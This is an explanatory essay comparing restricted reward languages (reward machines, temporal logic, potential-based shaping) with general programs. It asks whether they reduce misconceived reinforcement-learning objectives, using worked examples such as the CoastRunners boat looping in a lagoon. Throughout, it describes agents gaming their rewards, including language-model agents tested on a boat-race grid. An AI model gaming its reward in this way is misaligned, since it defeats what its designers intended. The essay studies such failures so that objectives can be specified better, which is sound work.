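# Does restricting what a reward function can express make misconceived objectives rarer or more common?

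## What a reward language is, and what counts as a misconceived objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that sets this number. A *policy* gives the probability of each action the agent could take in each state. Training gradually changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

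Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. Most training methods multiply a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The sum is the *discounted return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The score of a policy $\pi$ is its average return, written $J(\pi)$. A reward function therefore ranks all possible policies from best to worst, and for most purposes only the ranking matters. Doubling every reward doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking.

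Environments do not come with reward functions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that "someone must program those reward functions", even when the agent is a robot in the real world. A *reward language* is the notation that person uses, together with the set of reward functions it can express. Most designers use a general-purpose programming language such as Python. Others use a *restricted language*, such as a finite-state machine or a temporal logic, which can express fewer reward functions. The question is whether the restriction makes designers more or less likely to ask for the wrong thing.

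An objective can be misconceived only relative to what its designer actually wants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates the two in a set of small test environments. Each environment has a visible reward function, which the agent trains on, and a hidden performance function, which scores the agent by what the designers wanted. Outside a test suite, nobody has the hidden function, which is only implicit in the behaviour that the designer would approve on full reflection. This is the *true reward*, and the reward function used in training is a *proxy* for it. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward or fails to raise it.

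### The boat race

The standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

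Leike and colleagues rebuilt the race on a small grid. A square track of eight cells runs around a wall, and four of the cells carry arrows pointing clockwise. The boat earns 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point for every step. One lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Eight steps on and off a single arrow cell earn the same total, because the boat enters that cell four times in the arrow's direction. The visible reward function therefore gives both boats the same score. The hidden function, which counts clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion, gives the first boat one lap and the second boat zero.

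A tie like this is enough to cause problems. *Traversing the solution space*, a 2026 study of neural networks that reuses the grid, needed well-behaved boats to start with.

Training on the visible rewards could not supply them. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, an agent that trains on those rewards alone discovers the loop by itself.

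### One task in three notations

Suppose a designer wants the boat to finish the race and regards the targets as a bonus. In a general-purpose language the reward function might look like this:

```
def reward(step):
    r = 0
    if step.hit_target:
        r = r + 10
    if step.crossed_finish:
        r = r + 100
    return r
```

The race ends when the boat crosses the line. Suppose each target is worth 10 points and the finish is worth 100. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99, and let the course take sixty steps with eleven targets on the way. The boat hits a target every five steps wherever it goes. A boat that races gets a discounted return of about 137, with 82 from targets and 55 from the finish. A boat that circles in the lagoon forever gets 194, so racing is the better policy only if the finish is worth more than 204.

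A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that reads named events and pays rewards on its transitions. Separate code, the labelling function, decides which events have occurred. Written as a machine, the same reward function has one working state:

| State | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| racing | target | 10 | racing |
| racing | finish | 100 | done |
| racing | neither | 0 | racing |

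The reward machine has the same flaw, because this objective is simple enough to express without a general program. More states would give the machine a memory. If passing each buoy around the course were also an event, the designer could reward one target after each buoy and nothing more until the boat reached the next buoy in order. The boat would then gain nothing by staying in the lagoon. But the memory is finite, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine cannot count how many times the agent has reached a state. It can count to twenty by using twenty states, but in a race of unlimited length it cannot apply the rule "reward a target only while the boat has passed more buoys than it has hit targets", which a program can implement in a few lines.

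*Temporal logic* is a logic for statements about sequences of events. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, adds four operators to ordinary logic: next, always ($\Box$), eventually ($\Diamond$) and until ($\mathcal{U}$). The race might become

$$\Diamond\,\text{finish} \;\wedge\; (\neg\text{finish}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{target}),$$

which means that the boat eventually finishes and does not finish before it has hit a target. The formula is false for the boat in the lagoon, so circling earns nothing. But the targets have stopped being a bonus. A formula is either true or false of a whole run, so it can make a target compulsory or leave it out, and it has no way to rank two targets above one. It is also silent about speed: a boat that drifts over the line after an hour satisfies it as fully as the fastest boat.

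Designers can soften this by attaching numbers to several formulas. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, a 2025 paper on turning such formulas into rewards, does so for a robot that must cross an island.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* pairs "never in the water" with a reward of 100, "eventually at the goal" with 50, and a formula that is always true with −1. For the boat, a reward of 100 for "eventually finish" and 10 for "eventually hit a target" would restore the bonus. If each formula gives its reward only once per run, the boat can earn at most 10 in the lagoon. The drawback is that every target after the first is worth nothing.

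### What "less expressive" means

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) define one language as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They compared 17 ways of stating objectives under this definition and found many of them incomparable.

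Reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express objectives that the other cannot. A reward machine can rank three boats strictly by how many targets they hit, which a formula alone cannot do. A formula can instead capture the 'difference between a small chance and none. If a boat circles in a lagoon and on each circuit leaves for the finish line with some fixed probability, "eventually finish" holds with certainty however small that probability is, but never holds if it is zero. The discounted return from a reward machine cannot jump like this, because it changes smoothly as the probability shrinks. Reward languages therefore cannot all be ordered from narrow to wide, and moving from one restricted language to another can remove some possible objectives while adding others.

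Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, propose fixing the CoastRunners objective by rewarding the boat for hitting targets on condition that it eventually finishes. They point out that neither a reward machine nor a logical formula can state this objective directly, so they combine the two into a wider language, in which a logical condition takes priority and the discounted reward decides among the policies that meet it. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a boat that circles for a thousand steps and then crosses the line meets the condition and can collect more reward than a boat that races. The wider language lets designers express a better objective, but they still have to work out what that objective is.

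### Bugs and misconceptions

Suppose the programmer types the line `r = r + 10` twice under the same condition, so that each target awards 20 points instead of the intended 10. This is an *implementation bug*: the code computes something other than what its author meant. Now suppose each target awards 10 points as intended, but the boat circles when the programmer wanted it to win the race. This is a *misconceived objective*, a proxy that computes what its author meant it to compute, where what the author meant was wrong or incomplete. CoastRunners is an example, because the game added up its points correctly and the mistake was assuming that those points measured racing.

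Missing conditions are a common source of misconceived objectives. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on another but also when it lies upside down, so the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, conditions that are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block.

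You can't tell from the text of a reward function alone whether its fault is a bug or a misconceived objective. If the boat's designer meant to type 1000 for the finish and typed 100, the program above has a bug, but if the designer meant 100, the same program is misconceived. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) shows the same thing with faults planted on purpose. All of them are small edits to training code or to an environment, but some are plain errors in a constant, while others create a perverse incentive. For example, one traffic-light reward favours throughput per second, which encourages rapid switching while the queues grow.

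Some cases are hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It exploited a bug in the simulator's physics, not in the reward function, and they attribute the failure to the designer's false assumption that the physics was sound. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly divides reward hacking into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environment define the task together. The tomato-watering task of Leike and colleagues is even harder to classify. The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it makes them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. One could blame the objective, which should have concerned the tomatoes themselves, or the sensor that reports on them.

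Bad behaviour can also come from weak training, even when the reward function is not at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom tool for reinforcement learning that includes a grid with a pit the agent should avoid. When the reward for the pit is +5, a poorly trained agent heads for it, although the best policy under the written rewards does not. When the reward is +20, heading for the pit is the best policy. Both agents behave alike, and the tool's authors at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking. Telling the cases apart requires computing the best policy for the reward function as written and comparing the agent's behaviour with it.

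Newer agents raise the same difficulty. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the boat race grid without describing the objective or the rewards. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looped between two cells, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. GPT-5-mini collected only about 9 of roughly 50 possible points of visible reward, so it was not exploiting that reward well, even though its loop resembles the one in the lagoon. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, raised its hidden score from −9 to 22 when told to complete laps, still far below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without instructions. Part of the failure therefore had nothing to do with how the objective was stated.

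The distinction matters because bugs and misconceived objectives have different remedies. To find a bug, one compares the code with what its author meant. Tests can do this, and so can a second programmer working from the author's description, without judging whether the description was wise. This comparison can't reveal a misconceived objective, because the code matches what its author meant. The correction has to come from outside the specification, either from watching what the agent does or from people who notice that the stated goal leaves something out. The remedies that OpenAI proposed after CoastRunners were all of this kind, including human demonstrations of the race and human feedback on the agent's attempts. A language can therefore reduce the number of bugs, for instance by making reward functions shorter, without reducing the number of misconceived objectives, so evidence about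 bugs is weak evidence about misconceived objectives.

### Two distances

The disagreement over restricted languages is easier to follow with a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. The obvious measure, the sum of the squared differences between their rewards, is misleading because it doesn't reflect how the functions rank policies. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a function that is far from the original by this measure, although both rank every policy the same. If the rewards are very small, a function with all the signs flipped is close to the original but ranks the policies in the opposite order.

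Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, constructed a family of distances without this defect. The calculation removes the differences between reward functions that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescales what is left to a common size, and then measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies identically. One version runs from 0 to 1. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 1 means the rankings are roughly opposite, and a distance near 0.5, where almost all pairs of reward functions lie, means they are roughly unrelated.

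The distance also limits the damage. Let $R^*$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the reward function the designer wrote, and suppose training moves the agent from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that $\hat R$ ranks at least as high. Then, with $J^*$ for the score under the true reward and $U$ for a fixed constant,

$$J^*(\pi_1) - J^*(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J^*(\pi) - \min_\pi J^*(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R^*, \hat R).$$

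The left side is the loss measured by the designer's real standard. Skalse and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound by showing that there is always some such pair of policies with a loss of at least a smaller constant times the same quantity.

Like any distance, this one obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Let the third point be $R_L$, the reward function closest to the true reward among all those the language $L$ can express. Then

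$$d(R^*, \hat R) \;\le\; \underbrace{d(R^*, R_L)}_{\text{language gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{d(R_L, \hat R)}_{\text{designer's error}}.$$

The grid version of the boat race has a language gap of zero for reward machines. Its true reward adds a point for each clockwise move and subtracts one for each counter-clockwise move, so it depends only on the latest step, and a reward machine with a single state can express any such function. All of the distance is therefore designer's error. If the designer instead wants the objective Hahn and colleagues describe, in which hitting targets counts only if the boat eventually finishes, a reward machine cannot express it directly, and part of the distance may come from the language, however careful the designer is.

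The case for restriction, put in these terms, is that it shrinks the designer's error: a small machine or a short formula is easier to get right, or at least easier to check. The case against is that restriction widens the language gap, because the designer has to settle for a cruder stand-in. There is also a view on which the choice of language hardly matters, since training will exploit whatever distance remains. The formal result behind that view, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, is that over all stochastic policies

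 two reward functions can be safe from hacking only if one of them is constant. The result depends on allowing every stochastic policy; *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* also shows that less trivial safe pairs always exist among deterministic policies.

The inequality organises these arguments but does not settle any of them. It gives an upper bound, and its two terms can partly cancel. If restriction lowers the designer's error and raises the language gap, the bound alone does not determine which change is larger. The language gap is also the minimum distance between the true reward and anything the designer writes, because $R_L$ is the closest function the language offers. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover only a single environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the latest step. Reward machines fit these conditions once the machine's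 state counts as part of the environment's state. A bare temporal-logic formula fits less well, because its score is the probability that it is true rather than a discounted sum. In practice, nobody can calculate a distance to the true reward, because nobody has that reward written down.

### How often and how much

Making misconceived objectives rarer is different from making them less harmful. Under a strict definition, almost every proxy is misconceived, because the smallest difference in ranking makes its distance from the true reward greater than zero. Leike and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to write an error-free reward function for any reasonably complex real-world task. A useful count therefore needs a threshold, and should include an objective only when that distance, or the loss the objective leads to, is large enough to matter.

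*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a proxy is hackable, meaning that an agent could raise it at the expense of the true reward, is not enough to determine whether the trained policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Misconceived objectives can also be more frequent but less harmful in one reward language than in another. A designer who cares about speed but has only bare temporal logic will specify the race slightly wrong every time, usually producing a slow boat. A designer with a general-purpose language may get it right nine times out of ten and on the tenth send the boat to the lagoon. The harm also depends on the agent. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer algorithm would miss, so the same reward function can be harmless with one agent and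 harmful with another.

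## The case that restriction makes design flaws rarer

The case for restriction is that it can reduce the designer's error, the gap between the best reward function a language can express and the one the designer writes. Designers can reliably answer more questions about a draft written in a restricted language, which gives them a better chance of finding its flaws before an agent does. This reasoning comes from web architecture and computer security and was not developed with reward functions in mind.

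### Least power on the web and in network protocols

*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) advises choosing the least powerful computer language that suits the purpose. It is a short finding published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. The main reason it gives is that information in less powerful languages is easier to reuse. If someone publishes weather data in a plain declarative format, other people's programs can average it, plot it or combine it with something else. A Java applet may display the same weather more attractively, but a search engine cannot tell that the applet is about weather, because learning what such a program does generally requires running it. The paper also says that programs in simpler languages are easier to analyse, so their security problems are easier to identify.

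Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, makes a stronger claim. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues trace many break-ins to the languages in which programs receive their input. If the input language is too complex, no algorithm can separate valid from invalid input in every case, and programmers write checks that leave gaps. One of their examples is a certificate, which a website uses to prove its identity, that listed several names. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both of the banks it named, and Firefox accepted it for any site. Their remedy is to design input languages that need the weakest possible parser (the component that reads the input). In a longer report, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), they cite the W3C's rule as similar to their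 own.

Neither group wrote about objectives. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, by von Hippel and Miyazono, applies the approach to language models, but only to the structured data they produce and the tools they operate. Applying the argument to rewards is therefore a reconstruction, which runs roughly as follows. A reward function resembles a parser, since it takes the agent's behaviour as input and determines what is rewarded. The agent takes the attacker's role, because training tries many behaviours and reinforces those that earn rewards. If the reward language is weak enough for a checker to work out in advance which behaviours earn rewards, designers can look for surprises before training starts.

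Mendelsohn (2012) limited his rule to publishing on the web. When a contributor to a W3C mailing list paraphrased it as advice to choose the least powerful way of implementing anything, he replied that this was "way too strong". The reconstruction therefore needs its own reasons, and the best one is mathematical.

### What a checker can work out in advance

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about yes-or-no questions that concern what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. "Does this reward function ever give reward for hitting a target?" is one such question.

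The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to have no general solution. Let `P` be any program, and consider this reward function:

```
def reward(step):
    run(P)
    return 10 if step.hit_target else 0
```

The function rewards targets if `P` stops and never returns a number if `P` runs forever. An algorithm that could always determine whether a reward function rewards targets could therefore determine whether `P` stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

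Requiring a reward function to return promptly doesn't help. At step $t$ of the race, the function could run `P` for only $t$ steps and award 10 points if `P` has stopped by then. Every call ends, but whether the function ever awards the points still depends on whether `P` stops.

The theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't prevent anyone from analysing a particular one. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn grant that anyone can tell what `print "2+2"` will do, and most reward functions look more like that line than like the trick above. For the version with prompt answers, the difficulty also depends on runs of unlimited length. If a boat has four possible actions and every race stops after sixty steps, a checker could in principle try every sequence of actions, though $4^{60}$, or about $10^{36}$, is too many to try in practice.

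For finite-state machines, simple algorithms answer the corresponding questions. *Reachability* is the question of whether the machine can ever enter a given state. The checker marks the starting state, then repeatedly marks every state that can be reached from a marked state by one event, until it finds no new ones. *Emptiness* is the question of whether the machine accepts no sequence of events, which is true if this marking never reaches an accepting state. A designer who has accidentally demanded two incompatible things would discover the mistake through the emptiness check.

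Two machines have *equivalence* if they give the same rewards for every sequence of events. The checker runs them side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states in which some event produces different rewards. Machines with five and eight states have at most forty pairs, and if the machines differ, the search produces a sequence of events that shows how. Designers can use this check to compare a revised draft with the old one. Sassaman and colleagues note that equivalence remains decidable for deterministic context-free grammars, a somewhat wider class that adds a simple stack to the finite memory. It is undecidable for the classes above that, so a language can lose this check long before it becomes a full programming language.

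A checker for reward machines could also check objectives written in other notations. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe work that translates several formal languages into reward machines, though its purpose was faster learning. Their definition of reward machines is also broader than these guarantees allow. In the full definition, each machine state outputs a function that computes reward from the environment's latest step, and a designer may write that function in any language. Only what they call *simple* reward machines give fixed numbers as rewards, and even in these the labelling function can be arbitrary code.

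### A check on the boat race

In another version of the boat race, the reward machine keeps the same rewards (10 for a target, 100 for the finish) and the same discount factor of 0.99, but the targets are now ten steps apart. The boat passes them at steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and crosses the finish line at step 60, which ends the race. At the first target it can also turn off into a lagoon, where a ten-step circuit brings it back to the same target just as it reappears.

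The check takes three steps:

1. Pair every position on the map with every working state of the machine. The course has 61 positions from start to finish, the lagoon adds 9, and the machine has one working state, which makes 70 pairs.
2. Delete the move that crosses the finish line.
3. Search the remaining moves for a cycle whose rewards add up to more than zero. Standard graph algorithms do this quickly, and when no reward is negative it is enough to find a loop that contains a payment.

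In this example the search finds one cycle, the lagoon circuit, which gives 10 points every ten steps. The designer learns before training that the boat can keep scoring points forever without finishing.

Whether an agent would prefer to do so is a matter of comparing returns:

$$\text{circling:}\quad 10\,(\gamma^{10}+\gamma^{20}+\dots)=\frac{10\,\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}\approx 94.6$$

$$\text{racing:}\quad 10\,(\gamma^{10}+\dots+\gamma^{50})+100\,\gamma^{60}\approx 37.4+54.7=92.1$$

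Circling wins by about 2.5 points, which few people would guess from the numbers 10 and 100. Both boats have earned the same up to step 59. At step 60 the racing boat collects the finish, while the circling boat collects a target then and every ten steps afterwards. At that moment, those targets are worth $10/(1-\gamma^{10})$, or about 104.6. A finish worth 105 would therefore make racing the better policy, but the search would still report the lagoon circuit. Finding a cycle is a warning, and the designer still has to calculate the best policy to know whether an agent has reason to follow the cycle.

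Both calculations need a map of the environment, including where the events happen and when the targets come back. If moves have uncertain results, the second also needs the probability of each result. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent lacks this information, and the designer often lacks it too. A real video game has too many combinations of position, speed and target timers to list. A checker would have to use a simplified map, and if that map leaves out the lagoon, the search will miss the problem.

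A checker can examine the machine even without a map. The "target" row gives a reward of 10 and leads back to the state it started from, so an agent might be able to collect the reward repeatedly if targets can reappear. But the same search works on some unrestricted programs. The Python version of this reward function reads only the latest step, so a checker could call it once for each move on the map and get the same table. The reward machine's advantage is that its memory is guaranteed to be finite. A Python function can record the whole race, and the list of pairs may then be endless.

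No version of the check can determine whether a cycle is unwanted. In the grid race of Leike and colleagues, the intended lap is a cycle with positive reward, and so is moving on and off one arrow. The search would list both, and a person would have to identify the intended one.

### Potential-based shaping

One restriction on *reward shaping* removes a whole class of misconceived objectives without anyone having to check or judge them. Reward shaping means adding bonuses for progress, which designers do because an agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it finds any reward. The agent can end up pursuing the bonuses instead of the goal. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent learning to ride a bicycle a bonus for progress towards its goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

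Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, restricted such bonuses to a single form. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, for instance an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

However badly the designer chooses $\Phi$, these bonuses cannot change which policy is optimal. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

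$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate term, such as $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ or $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. After $n$ steps only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ remain, and the second approaches zero as $n$ grows if the potential is bounded. Every policy that starts from $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. In a task that ends, the potential of the final state must be zero; otherwise the total would include a term that depends on where and when the run ended.

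Suppose the boat's designer cares only about the finish, still worth 100, and wants the targets only as guidance. The potential is 10 for each target passed along the course, and zero once the race is over. A boat that heads for the lagoon earns 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9 when it reaches the first target. After that its potential stays at 10, so it loses 0.1 on each further step. Discounted over an endless run, these losses add up to 9.9 and cancel the gain. The racing boat earns a bonus at all five targets, but it loses a little on every step between them and 50 when it crosses the line, so its discounted total is also zero. Only the reward for finishing then affects the return, which is 54.7 for racing and zero for circling.

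The restriction is also no tighter than necessary. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses outside this form. They also gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals, which suggests that the form can express much of what designers want from a bonus. Krakovna and colleagues similarly interpreted the CoastRunners targets as shaping rewards that were not based on a potential and so changed the best policy.

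The protection covers only the bonuses. If the designer writes the targets into the base reward, at 10 points each, then circling beats racing by 94.6 to 92.1, and shaping with any potential preserves the difference of 2.5. Shaping therefore preserves a misconceived base reward as well as it preserves a good one. Many learning methods keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that each action leads to. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the bonuses. The bonuses thus give the agent a head start and have little to do with the goal. They are safe because the designer states the objective in the base reward, which the theorem does not restrict.

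### From easier analysis to fewer misconceptions

Even when an objective is easy to analyse, someone must still ask the question that would expose its flaw and recognise the answer as bad. LangSec depends less on this, because a protocol defines valid input and programmers can test a parser against that definition. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues describe two common patterns in the faults that LangSec targets: checks that fail to confirm what a program assumes about its input, and components that interpret the same input differently. Both are closer to implementation bugs than to misconceived objectives, and the reward machine for the boat race has neither.

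Hahn and colleagues give an example of a small, fully analysable reward machine that still leads to bad behaviour. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each completed round. A dangling wire blocks the direct route between two of the rooms. The robot can take a detour, or it can try to fix the wire and use the shorter route from then on, but each attempt at the repair has a one-in-five chance of disabling the robot.

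Suppose each side of the square takes three steps and each round earns 1 point. The short round then takes 12 steps, or 18 with the detour. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, patrolling safely forever has a return of about 5.0. Trying the repair at once has an expected return of 0.8 × 7.8, or about 6.2, so the best policy is to risk the robot. A cycle search would report the patrol, which is what the designer wanted. A query for the probability that the robot eventually stops patrolling would return one in five under this policy, but the designer would have to think of asking it, and somebody who had thought of it would probably have written a different objective.

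Toro Icarte and colleagues, who invented reward machines, acknowledge that designers may forget to penalise harmful side effects and that agents may find unintended ways to collect reward. They write that reward machines "in general do not address this problem" but may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time.

Defenders of restriction can reply, without relying on checkers, that a narrow language makes designers say what they want. The CoastRunners boat race gives this some support. Hahn and colleagues trace the failure there to an unstated assumption that the agent would naturally want to finish. In bare temporal logic, a designer cannot award points for hitting targets and hope that the agent will race as a result. The designer has to state in the formula what counts as success, and will quite likely write "eventually finish".

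But the kind of language matters more here than how narrow it is. The reward machine is also restricted, yet the misconceived points table could be written as one line for line. A Python programmer can adopt the same discipline by giving no reward until the boat has finished. Similarly, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn observe that programs in functional languages such as Haskell may be easier to analyse than those in languages like Java, although both kinds of language can compute the same things.

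A statement in strict notation can still be empty. In *SpecRL* (2026), a model learns by reinforcement to write formal specifications for programs, which a verifier then checks. A specification that promises only `true` passes the check and could score higher than a serious attempt that failed, so the system gives it zero reward. A human designer is less likely to write an empty specification, but may well write down the part of an intention that is easy to formalise and leave out the rest. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts finding the traffic lights in a picture, which designers can describe precisely, with the many tasks where mathematical language fails to capture the nuances of what they intend. In those tasks, having to be precise may reveal a hidden assumption or may cause the designer to drop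 it. Experiments on how well people read formal specifications offer evidence about which is more common.

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also warn in the W3C finding that a language must be powerful enough to solve the problem, and that clumsy attempts to work around one that is too limited easily produce complexity and confusion. If a designer needs thirty machine states to express what would take three lines of Python, a program can analyse the reward function completely, but a colleague may no longer be able to follow it.

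## The case that restriction makes design flaws more common

Every reward language leaves some objectives out. A designer whose objective the language cannot express has to write the nearest one it allows, and an agent trained on that substitute may find behaviour that scores well on it and badly on the original. If so, restriction can produce misconceived objectives even when designers know exactly what they want. Hahn and colleagues make this criticism of reward machines, which they think fail to capture intuitive specifications and so lead to undesirable behaviour. The wider argument about restricted languages in general is a reconstruction that combines theorems about what particular languages cannot express with examples of agents exploiting a crude proxy.

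### Tasks beyond a step-by-step reward

Reinforcement learning commonly restricts reward functions to be *Markov*, which means the reward depends only on where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up in the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such functions can express. They imagined a designer who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learning agent through rewards alone. She may want to specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. They proved that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward function captures.

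Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and it is easy to picture as a robot with two lamps. The robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and on each visit it sets the lamp there to on or off. Alice wants one lamp on and the other off, and doesn't mind which. A Markov reward function can only attach a number to each choice in each room, so a policy's score is a contribution from one room plus a contribution from the other. It follows that

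$$J(\text{on, off}) + J(\text{off, on}) = J(\text{on, on}) + J(\text{off, off}),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the two acceptable policies tie for the best score, the two unacceptable ones must reach that score as well.

A reward machine can express this task by using states that record the robot's last choice. It gives a point whenever the next choice is different, so both acceptable policies earn a point on every step after the first, and the other two earn nothing.

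The gap does Alice little harm, though. She can give up her indifference and reward "on" in the first room and "off" in the second, which makes one of her acceptable policies the single best one. Bob then loses the freedom to choose between them. An inexpressible task leads to a bad objective only when every expressible substitute is bad, and the theorem does not address whether that happens.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how often no Markov reward function can express a set of acceptable policies. They drew random sets, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions, and ran an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed, and the share that could be fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But real designers don't choose acceptable policies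 at random, so these shares don't show how often they would run into this limit.

The paper also shows that a task can be expressible in each of two environments and still have no single Markov reward function that works in both, which is a problem for a designer who isn't sure where the agent will run. Its algorithm for designing reward functions is efficient only because it may use any number as a reward. When the reward function can produce only finitely many values, a version of the design problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. A language that allows only a few reward levels could therefore make a good reward function harder to find even where one exists.

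### What each language leaves out

Adding memory lets a reward function express more objectives, but not all of them. Subramani and colleagues compared all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms and found five that can each express a ranking of policies that the other four cannot. Two of the five are reward machines and linear temporal logic. The third, *limit average reward*, scores an endless run by its average reward per step, so events that happen only near the start don't affect the score. The fourth, *regularised* reinforcement learning, adds a term for how a policy spreads its choices, such as a bonus for unpredictability. The fifth applies a function to the return after averaging it over runs, so it can express an objective such as "follow this route in at least half of all runs, and more than half is no better".

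No rule that scores single runs can express that last objective, because if the rule scores the route higher than the alternatives, taking it more often always raises the average score. This holds even for a general-purpose program that reads the whole run, so the unrestricted language can't express every objective either.

Whole-run scores can't express every ranking of gambles over runs, but this limit may be desirable. Subramani and colleagues connect it to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a decision theory result about choices between gambles. In an environment with finitely many possible runs, any ranking that a whole-run score can't express must violate independence or continuity. *Independence* requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. *Continuity* requires that nothing is so bad that even the tiniest chance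 of it outweighs an improvement elsewhere. A designer who accepts both axioms can therefore express their ranking with a whole-run score.

That defence does not apply to the restricted languages. Reward machines, temporal logic and limit average reward can each express only part of what a whole-run score can, and some of the goals they leave out are ordinary. Hahn and colleagues describe an office robot that should deliver mail and coffee, preferably fetching the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. This preference has three levels: mail first, coffee first and no delivery. When the results are certain, a single temporal-logic formula can distinguish only two levels.

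The designer must therefore drop the preference or make it a requirement. If the formula requires mail before coffee and the robot picks up the coffee first, nothing it does later in the run can make the formula true, so finishing the delivery earns it no more than standing still. The designer knew the objective and could have written it with numbers, but had to write a worse one because the language could not express it.

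### The office patrol

Hahn and colleagues' main example of a gap in reward machines is the patrol robot with the dangling wire. The robot earns more by risking the repair than by taking the detour on every round. With the route lengths and discount factor assumed earlier, the repair would earn more until the chance of losing the robot, 20 percent here, passed 35 percent.

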